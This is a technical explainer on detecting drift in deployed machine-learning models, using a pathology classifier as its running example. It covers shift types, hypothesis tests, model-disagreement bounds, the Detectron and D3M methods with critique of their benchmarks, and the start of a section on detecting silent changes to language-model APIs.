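# Reference-based drift detection for deployed machine learning models

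## What does it mean for a deployed model to drift, and what can it be compared with?

Drift detection means checking whether a deployed machine learning model still works as it did when its developers tested it. Such a model is a function fitted to past examples. A classifier, a very common type, assigns each input to one of a few categories, such as spam or not spam. Drift is any change over time, after deployment, in the inputs, the correct answers to them or the software that runs the model.

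A deployed model can drift without triggering an error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes systems that stay online and return technically valid responses while their predictions get worse. Uptime and response time, the usual measures of software health, stay normal. Measuring accuracy would reveal the decline, but it requires the correct answers, which often come late or never. Engineers therefore compare the model's present behaviour with a reference, such as a stored batch of data or a second model, and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

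### One classifier, three kinds of change

One example is a classifier, f, that receives digital scans of stained tissue, known as pathology slides, and outputs "tumour" or "no tumour". Its developers fitted it to slides from one hospital, each with a pathologist's diagnosis. We write x for a slide and y for its correct diagnosis.

The hospital buys a new scanner, or starts to accept biopsies from a clinic with older patients. The slides now look different, but a pathologist would still give any given slide the same diagnosis. This is called covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each diagnosis given the slide, p(y|x), does not. Accuracy may fall or hold steady, depending on how well f handles the new slides.

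Now suppose the slides stay the same, but a professional body moves the line between a borderline lesion and a cancer. Some slides whose correct label was "no tumour" last year should be labelled "tumour" this year, but the classifier still applies last year's line. Such a change in p(y|x) is called concept shift.

Even if the slides and the standard stay the same, f itself can change, perhaps for the better, when somebody upgrades the library that decompresses the images or the vendor puts a new model behind the same web address. Many definitions of drift exclude this case. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, count only a change in the data between training and deployment as drift, and they add that the literature defines its subtypes inconsistently. But for a customer who rents a model over the internet,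 an unannounced software change may be the most likely of the three kinds of change.

Real cases do not always fit one category. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with an imagined pneumonia detector. Its developers train it on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January it marks 5% of patients as positive. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. This is label shift, in which p(y) changes while p(x|y), the distribution of images for each diagnosis, stays the same. Like covariate shift, it changes the mix of inputs, but it can also change p(y|x) when an input is ambiguous. For example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia in an epidemic than in August. When the input leaves no doubt about the label, as with a clearly written 7, p(y|x) stays the same.

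### Why nobody simply measures accuracy

Accuracy is the share of inputs the model answers correctly, and computing it requires a label, the correct answer, for each input. In pathology, a specialist has to provide the label, and a hospital that bought the classifier to save specialists' time will not pay for them to read every slide as well. In hard cases, the correct answer may become clear only months later, from the course of the patient's illness. Some labels never become available. For example, a bank does not learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. The model's output can also affect the outcome that would have served as the label. If the output leads a doctor to treat a patient, and the patient stays well, the outcome no longer shows whether the output was right.

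Labelling a small random sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With 100 labelled slides a month and a true accuracy of 95%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a fall of three points can easily be mistaken for chance variation.

The shortage of labels has shaped the field. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier review of 136 studies that does not cover large language models. It found that nearly half of the studies needed no labels. Scarce labels were named as a motive in 8% of industry sources, compared with 3% of academic papers. The reviewers suggest, as one explanation, that academic work often assumes that labels exist.

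### Four kinds of reference

The most familiar reference is a data sample, which is a stored batch of inputs, or of the model's outputs on them, from the training data or from a recent period when the model worked well. It provides a fixed mix of cases to compare against. An engineer compares this week's slides as a group with last year's, and no individual slide has a counterpart in the other batch.

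Stored outputs on a probe set hold the inputs themselves fixed. The engineer keeps, say, 200 slides, sends them to the classifier every week and compares each answer with the one on file. Since the slides are identical, any change in the answers must come from the model or its serving system. (Language models often pick their words partly at random, so there the comparison has to be between many answers and many answers.)

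A deployed model can be compared with a second model trained for the same task, usually called the reference model. The reference model stays fixed, while the live inputs may change. Both models process each incoming slide, and the engineer tracks how often their answers differ, which is called the disagreement rate. In their 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues call the second model an "auxiliary model" and list it as one of several substitutes for labels.

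An invariance rule specifies how a model's answers to related inputs should relate to each other, so it needs no fixed dataset or second set of answers for comparison. Tissue has no natural "up" on a glass slide, so rotating the image by 90 degrees should not change the model's diagnosis. If it does, at least one of the two answers is wrong, whatever the correct diagnosis is. A fairness check in the same review applies this kind of rule by changing a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, while keeping everything else constant, and testing whether the prediction stays the same.

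These references respond to different changes.

| Reference | New kinds of slide | New diagnostic standard | New served software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sample | Yes | No | Only if the comparison includes outputs |
| Probe set | No | No | Yes, if any stored answer changes |
| Second model | Where the two models react differently | Only if someone has retrained the second model | Yes, if answers change on live slides |
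| Invariance rule | Where answers become less stable | No | Where answers become more or less stable |

The middle column describes pure concept shift, which only new labels, or something that carries the same information, can reveal. If the standard changes while the slides and the software stay the same, the inputs and outputs are what they would have been without the change, so no test on them can detect it. This may be one reason why Naveed and colleagues, in the 2026 review, found monitoring of concept drift in only two of their 94 sources.

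### From a difference to an alarm

Two batches of slides always differ a little, so an engineer needs a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation. The standard tool is the hypothesis test, which starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed and yields a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that nothing has changed. The engineer picks a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below it. With a threshold of 0.05, a single test on unchanged data gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the risk of at least one false alarm grows each time the test is repeated.

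A two-sample test checks whether two batches could have come from the same distribution. Suppose the batches are 200 of the classifier's confidence scores from last year and 200 from this week. For every value z, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the share of scores at or below z in each batch, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

A permutation test can turn a gap into a p-value, and it works for almost any statistic. The test pools the 400 scores. In each of 99 rounds, it shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 200 and recomputes the gap. If three of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, then four of the 100 gaps, including the real one, are at least that large, so p = 4/100 = 0.04. This works because, if nothing has changed, the labels "last year" and "this week" are arbitrary, and the real split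 is equivalent to a random one.

The conformal p-value applies the same counting to a single new input. The engineer chooses a score that is high for unusual inputs, for instance one minus the model's confidence in its top answer, and stores the scores of 999 slides from a period of good service. A new slide arrives, and 19 of the stored scores are at least as large as its own. Counting the new slide itself,

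p = (19 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 20/1000 = 0.02.

If nothing has changed and the slides are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. A p-value of 0.02 or less then occurs at most 2% of the time. The method is attractive because this holds for any score and any model, even a bad one. A badly chosen score makes the method less sensitive to drift but doesn't change the false alarm rate. One low p-value is weak evidence of drift, because a laboratory that scans 500 slides a day should expect up to ten at 0.02 or below on an ordinary day. A persistent excess would be the sign of drift.

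The false alarm rate is how often an alarm goes off when the change it is meant to detect has not occurred. The detection rate, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of real changes that set it off. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, estimated both in a small simulation with census records, in which five detectors compared each day's batch with a fixed reference. Singh measured false alarms by counting alarm days in a 30-day month without drift. One detector used the population stability index, a measure from credit scoring that sorts a column's values into bins and adds up how far each bin's share has moved. With the customary threshold of 0.2 and batches of 50 rows, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 rows it averaged 1.6 alarm days, and with 300 it had none. Chance explains much of this, because with ten bins and 50 rows it produces an index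 of about 9/50, or 0.18, in a single column, and the dataset had 14 columns.

Singh measured the detection rate by shifting the age column by up to 20 years and counting the share of drift days with an alarm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reached 0.90. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares all columns at once, stayed near zero at its default settings, so its few alarms on drift-free days are weak evidence of its accuracy. The experiment covers one dataset, one altered column and five random seeds, and its false-alarm counts look oddly low. A test at the 0.05 level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the three statistical tests averaged fewer than one, which suggests that something in the set-up made them more conservative than their nominal level.

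### Stored samples, and alarms without damage

Much of the earlier work compared live data with a stored sample. This is difficult with images because a slide has millions of pixels, and two-sample tests lose power rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. Lipton and colleagues addressed this with Black Box Shift Detection, which runs the test on the classifier's outputs instead of the pixels. They proved that under three assumptions, the distribution of predicted labels changes if and only if the distribution of true labels changes. The first assumption is label shift, which means that each diagnosis looks the same as before. The second is that every diagnosis that now occurs also occurred in the training data. The third is that the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class, is invertible. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate,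 as long as its predictions carry some information about every class.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the new disease rate. In the pneumonia example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector marks 50% of true pneumonia cases and 0.05% of healthy patients as positive. In August, when 0.1% of patients are ill, it marks about 0.1% of all patients, which matches the true rate. In January it marks 5%. If the true rate is r, then 0.5r + 0.0005(1 − r) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 0.099. Nearly 10% of patients have pneumonia, twice the share the detector marks. (After submitting the paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used an estimator of this kind in 1966.) If a new scanner has changed the look of the images, the test may still detect a shift, but the 10% estimate is no longer valid.

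Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested the approach much more broadly. They took two standard collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), and altered the test images with noise, rotation, missing classes and adversarial changes. They then compared several ways of compressing an image before testing. The class probabilities from an ordinary classifier worked best overall, even where the label-shift assumption failed. At a significance level of 0.05, tests on those probabilities detected 51% of the simulated shifts from 200 images and 79% from 10,000, against 41% and 72% for tests on raw pixels. Faint noise was rarely detected, with a detection rate of 10% even from 10,000 images.

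Compressing images into model outputs loses information. Different batches of images can yield the same distribution of outputs, and a test that compares those distributions can't detect the change. For example, if a new stain makes the pathology classifier miss some tumours and flag an equal number of healthy slides, the share of "tumour" answers stays the same.

Some of the alarms were for harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects viewed from 0 to 175 degrees, then tested it on views from 180 to 355 degrees. The shift test clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. Even the official split of MNIST into training and test digits set off an alarm. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Thousands of researchers had treated the two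 sets as interchangeable, which was reasonable for classifying digits.

The test is working correctly when it raises such alarms. Its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal, and they were not. The test does not assess whether accuracy changed. More data makes the problem worse, because with a large enough sample even a trivial difference gives a tiny p-value. A busy laboratory will therefore get more alarms than a quiet one from the same harmless change.

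Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate harmful from harmless shifts by training another classifier to tell new images from stored ones. An expert then labels the images that this classifier most confidently marks as new, and the engineer checks the original model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this took two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there were images. They concede that obtaining all the true labels would be "prohibitive at deployment". Ackerman and colleagues avoided labels altogether by tracking only the model's confidence in its top answer. They expected that this method would probably not detect changes that left performance unaffected, which is what an operator wants. Its weakness is that a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

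Practitioners still rely on these comparisons. In the sources covered by the 2026 review, changes in inputs and predictions are among the most commonly monitored properties, usually with a fixed threshold or a measure of distance between distributions. Naveed and colleagues caution that a change in predictions does not by itself show that performance has fallen. It is mostly unknown how well the tools work outside the laboratory. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from industry sources and vendors' own claims.

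## How does disagreement with a second model reveal falling accuracy?

Comparing new slides with stored ones can detect a change in the inputs, but it gives little direct evidence about accuracy. A hospital can get more evidence by running a reference model, g, alongside its deployed classifier, f. When the two models give different answers for the same slide, at least one is wrong. Counting these disagreements requires no labels, and the count limits how often f can be wrong.

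### Bounds on the error rate

Let e_f be the share of this month's slides that f gets wrong, e_g the share that g gets wrong, and d the disagreement rate. Every disagreement involves an error by at least one of the models, so d cannot exceed e_f + e_g. And whenever f is wrong, either g is wrong too or g gives a different answer, so e_f cannot exceed e_g + d. Together,

d − e_g ≤ e_f ≤ d + e_g.

If g has an error rate of 5% and the two models disagree on 12% of slides, f's error rate is between 7% and 17%. In a batch of 1,000 slides, the models disagree on 120 and g is wrong on 50. If all 50 of g's errors fall among the disagreements, f is right on those 50 slides and wrong on the other 70. If none of them do, f is wrong on all 120 and also shares g's 50 errors, for a total of 170.

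The bounds hold for any number of possible answers. When there are only two, as with "tumour" and "no tumour", there is also an exact formula:

e_f = d − e_g + 2s

Here s is the share of slides that both models get wrong. It can range from zero, which gives f an error rate of 7%, to g's full error rate of 5%, which gives f an error rate of 17%. If the two models made their mistakes independently, s would equal e_f × e_g, and f's error rate would be about 7.8%.

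The 5% has to be g's error rate on this month's slides, which the hospital can't measure without labels. It only has a figure from an earlier test. If the new scanner has raised g's error rate to 12% and the models disagree on 12% of slides, the lower bound on f's error rate is zero and the upper bound is 24%. The lower bound is zero because g's mistakes might account for every disagreement. An engineer who still used 5% would wrongly conclude that f misreads at least 7% of slides.

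Disagreement between two models can rise while both error rates stay the same. Two models that give the same wrong answers on the same 6% of slides never disagree. If they later fail on separate sets of slides, each still 6% of the total, they disagree on 12%.

### Running a reference model in parallel

In the simplest set-up, g runs in the background and the doctor sees only f's answer. Each week, the engineer compares the disagreement rate with the rate from a period when labels confirmed that both models worked well. With 1,000 slides and a disagreement rate of 12%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a rise from 6% to 12% would be easy to detect. The hospital pays for the computing time to run g and has to keep g fixed, because updating it also changes the disagreement rate.

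Disagreements also show which slides are most worth labelling. Suppose a pathologist reads the 120 disputed slides and finds that f is wrong on 90 and g on 30. f's error rate on this batch is then exactly six percentage points higher than g's, because the two models agree on the other 880 slides and so make the same mistakes there. This comparison requires 120 labels instead of 1,000.

The method's main weakness is that it cannot detect errors that both models share. Suppose f starts with an error rate of 4% and g with 5%, and both are wrong on the same 2% of slides. By the formula above, they disagree on 5%. A new stain then causes both models to miss tumours on a further 15% of slides. Their error rates rise to 19% and 20%, but they still disagree on 5%, so no alarm goes off.

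### How often models make the same mistake

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models in three collections of results, covering 349, 71 and 20 models. In two of the collections, it measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, which was unsurprising because one was a version of the other with image input added. But it was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, although neither company had publicly stated any link between them. Both of these models were wrong on about 22% of all questions. If one had been monitoring the other, those shared failures would have produced almost no disagreements.

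In the same comparison, more accurate models were more likely to share mistakes. A more accurate reference model g narrows the bounds on f's error rate, but its errors are more likely to be f's errors too.

The pattern also appears on hard exam questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 failed the same 160 questions, each of which had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among those options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. Some of these seven questions may have mistakes in the answer key, which would produce the same result.

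More recent models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the same study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. The vote's lower accuracy is hard to explain without shared errors, unless many of the 15 models were far weaker than the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was often still wrong.

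All this evidence comes from fixed sets of questions, so it does not show whether drift makes models fail together more often. But it makes independent errors a poor assumption for language models, so a steady disagreement rate between two of them is weak evidence that both still work.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

The bounds apply to any two models, but a stronger result holds for models trained by the same procedure. Under one condition, their average disagreement rate equals their average error rate. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. The method has random elements, such as the network's initial settings, so each run produces a slightly different network.

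Imagine training very many such networks and showing all of them one slide, x. Let q_k(x) be the share that gives answer k. If we pick two of the networks at random, the first gives answer k with probability q_k, and the second gives some other answer with probability 1 − q_k. The chance that they disagree on x is therefore

Σ_k q_k(x) (1 − q_k(x)).

The condition is that the share of networks giving each answer is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often that answer is correct. (Alarm calibration, the setting of a threshold, is a different thing.) On slides where 80% of the networks answer "tumour", two random networks disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the shares are calibrated, 80% of these slides show a tumour. A random network then errs by answering "tumour" on a healthy slide, with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or "no tumour" on a diseased one, with probability 0.2 × 0.8. Its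 error rate is therefore also 32%.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) defines this match, the Generalization Disagreement Equality, as an average over all pairs of networks. In its experiments, the equality also held for individual pairs. If it holds for a given pair, an engineer without labels could estimate the error rate by training the network twice and counting the disagreements.

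Drift can break the condition. Suppose that at a new hospital, only half of the slides in the 80% group show a tumour. A randomly chosen network now makes mistakes on 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50% of the slides in this group, but two networks still disagree on only 32%. Disagreement would therefore underestimate the error rate in the situation the engineer most wants to detect.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replaced the estimate with a worst case. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their disagreement rate on the new data minus their disagreement rate on the old data:

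Δ(f, h) = d_new(f, h) − d_old(f, h)

If h were the correct labelling rule, each disagreement with f would be one of f's errors. So f's error rate on the new data equals its error rate on the old data plus Δ(f, correct rule). Nobody has the correct rule for the new data, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a classifier h whose training makes Δ(f, h) as large as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct rule, then, apart from sampling error,

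new error rate of f ≤ old error rate of f + Δ(f, critic).

Suppose f had an error rate of 4% on the old slides, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old slides and 21% of new ones. The discrepancy is 21 − 3 = 18 points, so f's error rate on the new slides is at most 4 + 18 = 22%. This is only an upper bound, so the error rate may still be 4%.

The title calls the bound "almost" provable because its condition cannot be proved without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the condition is plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with f, while the correct labels do not depend on f. They must also assume that training finds a strong enough critic. Like other methods without labels, this one cannot detect pure concept shift. If only the diagnostic standard changes, the bound stays near 4%, no matter how many labels change.

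### Detectron trains a classifier to disagree

A critic can also trigger an alarm. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) had already built such a detector, Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. The idea is that on some slides, the training data leave only one reasonable answer, so any other classifier that fits those data well will give the same answer as f, even if its training rewards it for differing. On unfamiliar slides, the training data may leave the answer open, and a small reward for differing is then enough to change the classifier's answer.

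The test takes five steps:

1. The engineer collects a batch of new, unlabelled slides, say 20, and records f's answer to each.
2. She trains another classifier of the same type as f on the original labelled slides and the 20 new ones together. On the original slides, training rewards the correct label. On the new slides, it rewards any answer other than f's.
3. She sets aside the new slides on which this classifier differs from f and trains another classifier to differ on the rest, up to five classifiers in all. The share of the 20 slides on which at least one of them differs from f is the batch's disagreement rate.
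4. She repeats the whole procedure 100 times with batches of 20 slides that come from the original hospital but played no part in training. This gives 100 disagreement rates without drift.
5. She raises an alarm if the new batch's rate is above the 95th percentile of those 100 rates.

The reward for disagreeing has to be small, or the new classifier would get worse at everything. Ginsberg and colleagues give each of the n new slides a weight of 1/(n + 1). With 20 new slides, the total weight is 20/21, slightly less than the weight of one original slide. In principle, then, one extra mistake on the original data outweighs disagreement on the whole batch.

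For the new slides, the training needs a loss, a number that it tries to make small, and that falls as the classifier moves away from f's answer. If there are N possible answers and the classifier gives answer c the probability p_c, the loss on slide x is

−(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log p_c, summed over every answer c except f(x).

The disagreement loss is smallest when f's answer has probability zero and the other answers are equally likely. With two possible answers, using this loss amounts to training on the opposite of f's label. Reversing the sign of the usual loss for matching f would make training unstable, because the reversed loss can fall without limit.

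A large neural network trained for too long can learn to disagree on every input. The disagreement rate then reaches 100% on old and new slides alike, and the test can no longer detect drift. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early, and suggest aiming for a disagreement rate of about 50% on data without drift. In a trial with batches of 100 small photographs, the gap between drifted and undrifted data peaked after about 50 training steps, but 10 steps were enough for almost perfect detection.

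Without drift, the new batch's disagreement rate lands in the top 5% about 5% of the time, so using the 95th percentile as the threshold sets the false alarm rate at about 5%. This is the ranking argument behind the conformal p-value, applied to whole batches. Ginsberg and colleagues prove a result for a version of the test that trains on half of the new batch and measures disagreement on the other half. They don't use that version, because a batch of ten slides is too small to split.

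Detectron was tested on three benchmarks in which a real change of source lowered the base classifier's accuracy. One of them, Camelyon17, is close to the pathology example. It contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the classifier has to find cancer in slides from a hospital it was not trained on. Detectron detected the change in 97% of ten-image batches, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Black Box Shift Detection, which compares the classifier's outputs on old and new images, detected it in 16%.

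A second comparison isolates the effect of training the models to disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues also measured disagreement among ordinary networks that they had trained independently on the same data, which is close to running a reference model in parallel. On Camelyon17, the base classifier's accuracy had fallen substantially, but this method detected only 10% of the drifted batches of ten images and 13% of the batches of 50. Shared errors among the networks would explain the low detection rates, though Ginsberg and colleagues did not measure those errors directly. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of everyday photographs, the ordinary networks detected 74% of the drifted batches of 50 images, compared with 83% for Detectron.

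Some evidence suggests that Detectron's disagreements occur on inputs the base classifier gets wrong. In the experiment with photographs, as Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers, accuracy rose on the images that all classifiers still agreed on. The images that dropped out early were therefore mostly ones the base classifier got wrong.

But the benchmarks do not show how Detectron behaves under harmless drift, since accuracy fell in all three. The 5% false alarm rate holds under the null hypothesis that old and new inputs come from the same distribution, so it does not cover harmless changes. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test can miss harmful drift if the base model comes from an underspecified class of models. The hospital also has to keep the original training data and train new classifiers for every batch it checks.

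### D3M samples alternatives instead

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that removes the need for retraining. (Krishnan is an author of both papers.) The earlier layers of a neural network turn a slide into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into an answer. Ordinary training finds a single set of weights for the last layer, while D3M learns a probability distribution over possible weights. The average serves as the deployed classifier, f, and random draws supply alternative last layers that should fit the training data about as well.

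Before deployment, the engineer takes a batch of held-out data without drift, the same size as the batches she plans to check later. She draws 5,000 alternative last layers, calculates how often each one disagrees with f on the batch, and records only the highest rate. She repeats this until she has 1,000 maximum rates. After deployment, she calculates the maximum for each new batch in the same way and raises an alarm if it is above the 90th percentile of the recorded ones.

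In an invented example with batches of 20 slides, the 90th percentile of the recorded maxima might be 30%, or six slides. If the last layer that disagrees most with f does so on eight of the 20 new slides, the new maximum is 40%, which triggers an alarm. With 5,000 draws, a few last layers will disagree with f on several slides by chance, but this affects the recorded maxima just as much as the new one.

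Once the engineer has recorded the maxima, the network's weights stay fixed and she no longer needs the training data. This suits hospitals, which often cannot keep patient records on the machine that runs the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three benchmarks with batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. In the third benchmark, UCI Heart Disease, the classifier predicts heart disease from nine measurements, such as age, cholesterol and resting blood pressure. The training data came from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, and the new data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. Each cell of the table gives the detection rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50.

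| Method | False alarm level | UCI Heart Disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Box Shift Detection | 5% | 13%, 22%, 46% | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% |
| Detectron, disagreement rate | 5% | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 45%, 88%, 100% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| D3M | 10% | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |

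The entropy version of Detectron averages the probabilities from f and the new classifiers and measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the possible answers. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare this measure between old and new slides.

D3M had a higher detection rate than Black Box Shift Detection in all nine settings. It beat the disagreement version of Detectron in three settings and the entropy version in one. Nguyen and colleagues left the entropy version out of their comparison.

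The table makes D3M look better than it is because the methods were tested at different false alarm levels. Nguyen and colleagues say they set the level at 10% for all experiments, but their figures for Detectron and Black Box Shift Detection are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. A higher false alarm level lets a method catch more real drift, so Detectron would probably be further ahead if the levels were equal.

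The choice of settings may also have helped D3M. For each batch size, Nguyen and colleagues picked settings that gave few false alarms on undrifted data and a high detection rate on harmful drift. A hospital can check for false alarms in advance, but it cannot tune its monitor on drift that has not happened. They also reported only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on held-out data, a reasonable filter that a hospital could apply too.

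On the heart data, D3M's detection rate varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations over ten runs of 19, 28 and 33 percentage points for batches of 10, 20 and 50 patients. A hospital may train its monitor only once, so with batches of 50 it could end up with one that detects nearly all harmful drift or one that misses most of it. The average detection rate fell from 38% to 25% when the batch grew from 10 patients to 20, which is probably noise, but it reached 93% with 100 patients and 99% with 200. Nguyen and colleagues call their method noisier than the others, but the published error margins aren't comparable, so they can't confirm this. Those for D3M describe the spread between training runs, while those for Detectron describe the uncertainty of an average over 100 batches.

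D3M's main claimed advantage is that it avoids raising alarms when drift is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on GEMINI, a collection of Canadian hospital records, with data on more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained it on records up to mid-2017 and ran it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The patients and their treatment changed, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's performance hardly fell. At a significance level of 0.05, D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods that compare distributions.

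A second test on the same records used a harmful shift. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Mortality was 7.8% in the older group and 0.8% in the younger one, and the model's performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew. D3M and all the other methods detected the change.

The years in which D3M raised no alarm are therefore the more informative result. A detector that rarely reacted to anything would also have raised none, but D3M did react to the change in age. That change, from young adults to the very old, is about as easy a case as a hospital could provide, and the two tests don't show how D3M handles the cases in between, such as a small shift that does moderate harm.

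### Where D3M's guarantees fail

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of D3M has a low false alarm rate and, with enough data, a high detection rate. The proofs cover tasks with two possible answers and assume that each input has one correct label, with no noise, and that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same after deployment. The idealised version searches through every classifier of a given type that performs well on the old data, while the real one draws 5,000 last layers and may miss important ones.

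Concept shift violates the assumption that the labeling rule stays constant. If a new diagnostic standard raises f's error rate from 5% to 20% while the slides stay the same, D3M still raises an alarm on only about 10% of batches, its ordinary false alarm rate.

Even without concept shift, the proofs cover a slightly different condition from the rise in f's error rate that a hospital wants to detect. They apply to "deteriorating" shifts, in which some classifier that performs well on the old data disagrees with f more often on the new data than on the old. If the correct labelling rule is among the classifiers considered, any rise in f's error rate meets this definition, because the rule makes no mistakes on the old data and its disagreements with f are f's errors. But a shift can also meet the definition when f's error rate has not risen.

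Suppose that at the old hospital, all tumour slides happened to go through a laboratory with a bluer stain. One classifier relies on the shape of the cells and another on the colour, and both are always right. At a new hospital, the colour has nothing to do with the diagnosis, so the two classifiers disagree on half of the slides. If f relies on shape, it is still always right and the alarm is false, but if f relies on colour, it is wrong half the time. The disagreement rate is 50% in both cases. The guarantee of few false alarms does not apply here, because this shift counts as deteriorating even when f is perfect.

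Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which their definition is supposed to coincide with a real rise in error. The disagreement between f and the other classifier must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is f's original error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs. That distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. Disagreement between the two classifiers is one such event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ. If κ is 20% and ε is 5%, disagreement would have to rise by 50 points, but it can rise by at most 20. No real shift can meet the condition, so it cannot be used to show that a D3M alarm means error has really risen.

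D3M can also miss a real decline. It compares the largest disagreement on new data with the largest on old data, which may already be high. If f has an error rate of 5%, another classifier with the same error rate may disagree with it on up to 10% of old slides. If drift then raises f's error rate to 9%, the correct rule disagrees with f on 9% of the new slides, which is still below 10%. Nguyen and colleagues show that if no other classifier in the search disagrees more, the detection rate is on the order of the false alarm rate, no matter how much data the hospital collects. They recommend starting with a more accurate f, because this leaves less room for disagreement on the old data.

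The real version of D3M can also miss a drop in accuracy because its alternatives differ from f only in the last layer. Suppose the earlier layers give tumours under a new stain the same features as healthy tissue. Every alternative that works on the old slides will then label these tumours "no tumour", so the disagreement rate will not rise. In that case, the 5,000 alternatives are no better than a single reference model that makes the same mistake as f.

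## How can users tell that the model behind an API has changed?

Detectron and D3M require the training data or the network's weights. A customer who rents a language model usually has neither, and the provider may change the model without notice. The customer's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a web address that accepts a prompt (the input text) and returns the model's answer. To detect a change, the customer can send the same probe set at intervals and compare the new answers with the stored answers from earlier runs.

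Suppose the hospital rents a language model to turn pathologists' notes into standard reports. The provider might fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to block a new kind of misuse, or quantize it (store its weights with fewer digits) to save computing costs. It might also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every customer's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on the platform X with an altered system prompt. The official explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

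### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing each new answer with the stored one works for the slide classifier, but with a language model it would constantly raise false alarms.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every token i in its vocabulary, it computes a score z_i, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

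P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The serving software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. T is the temperature, which the customer can usually set. At a temperature of 1, the random draws alone make two answers to the same prompt differ. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest logit gets all the probability, so a temperature of zero should always give the same answer.

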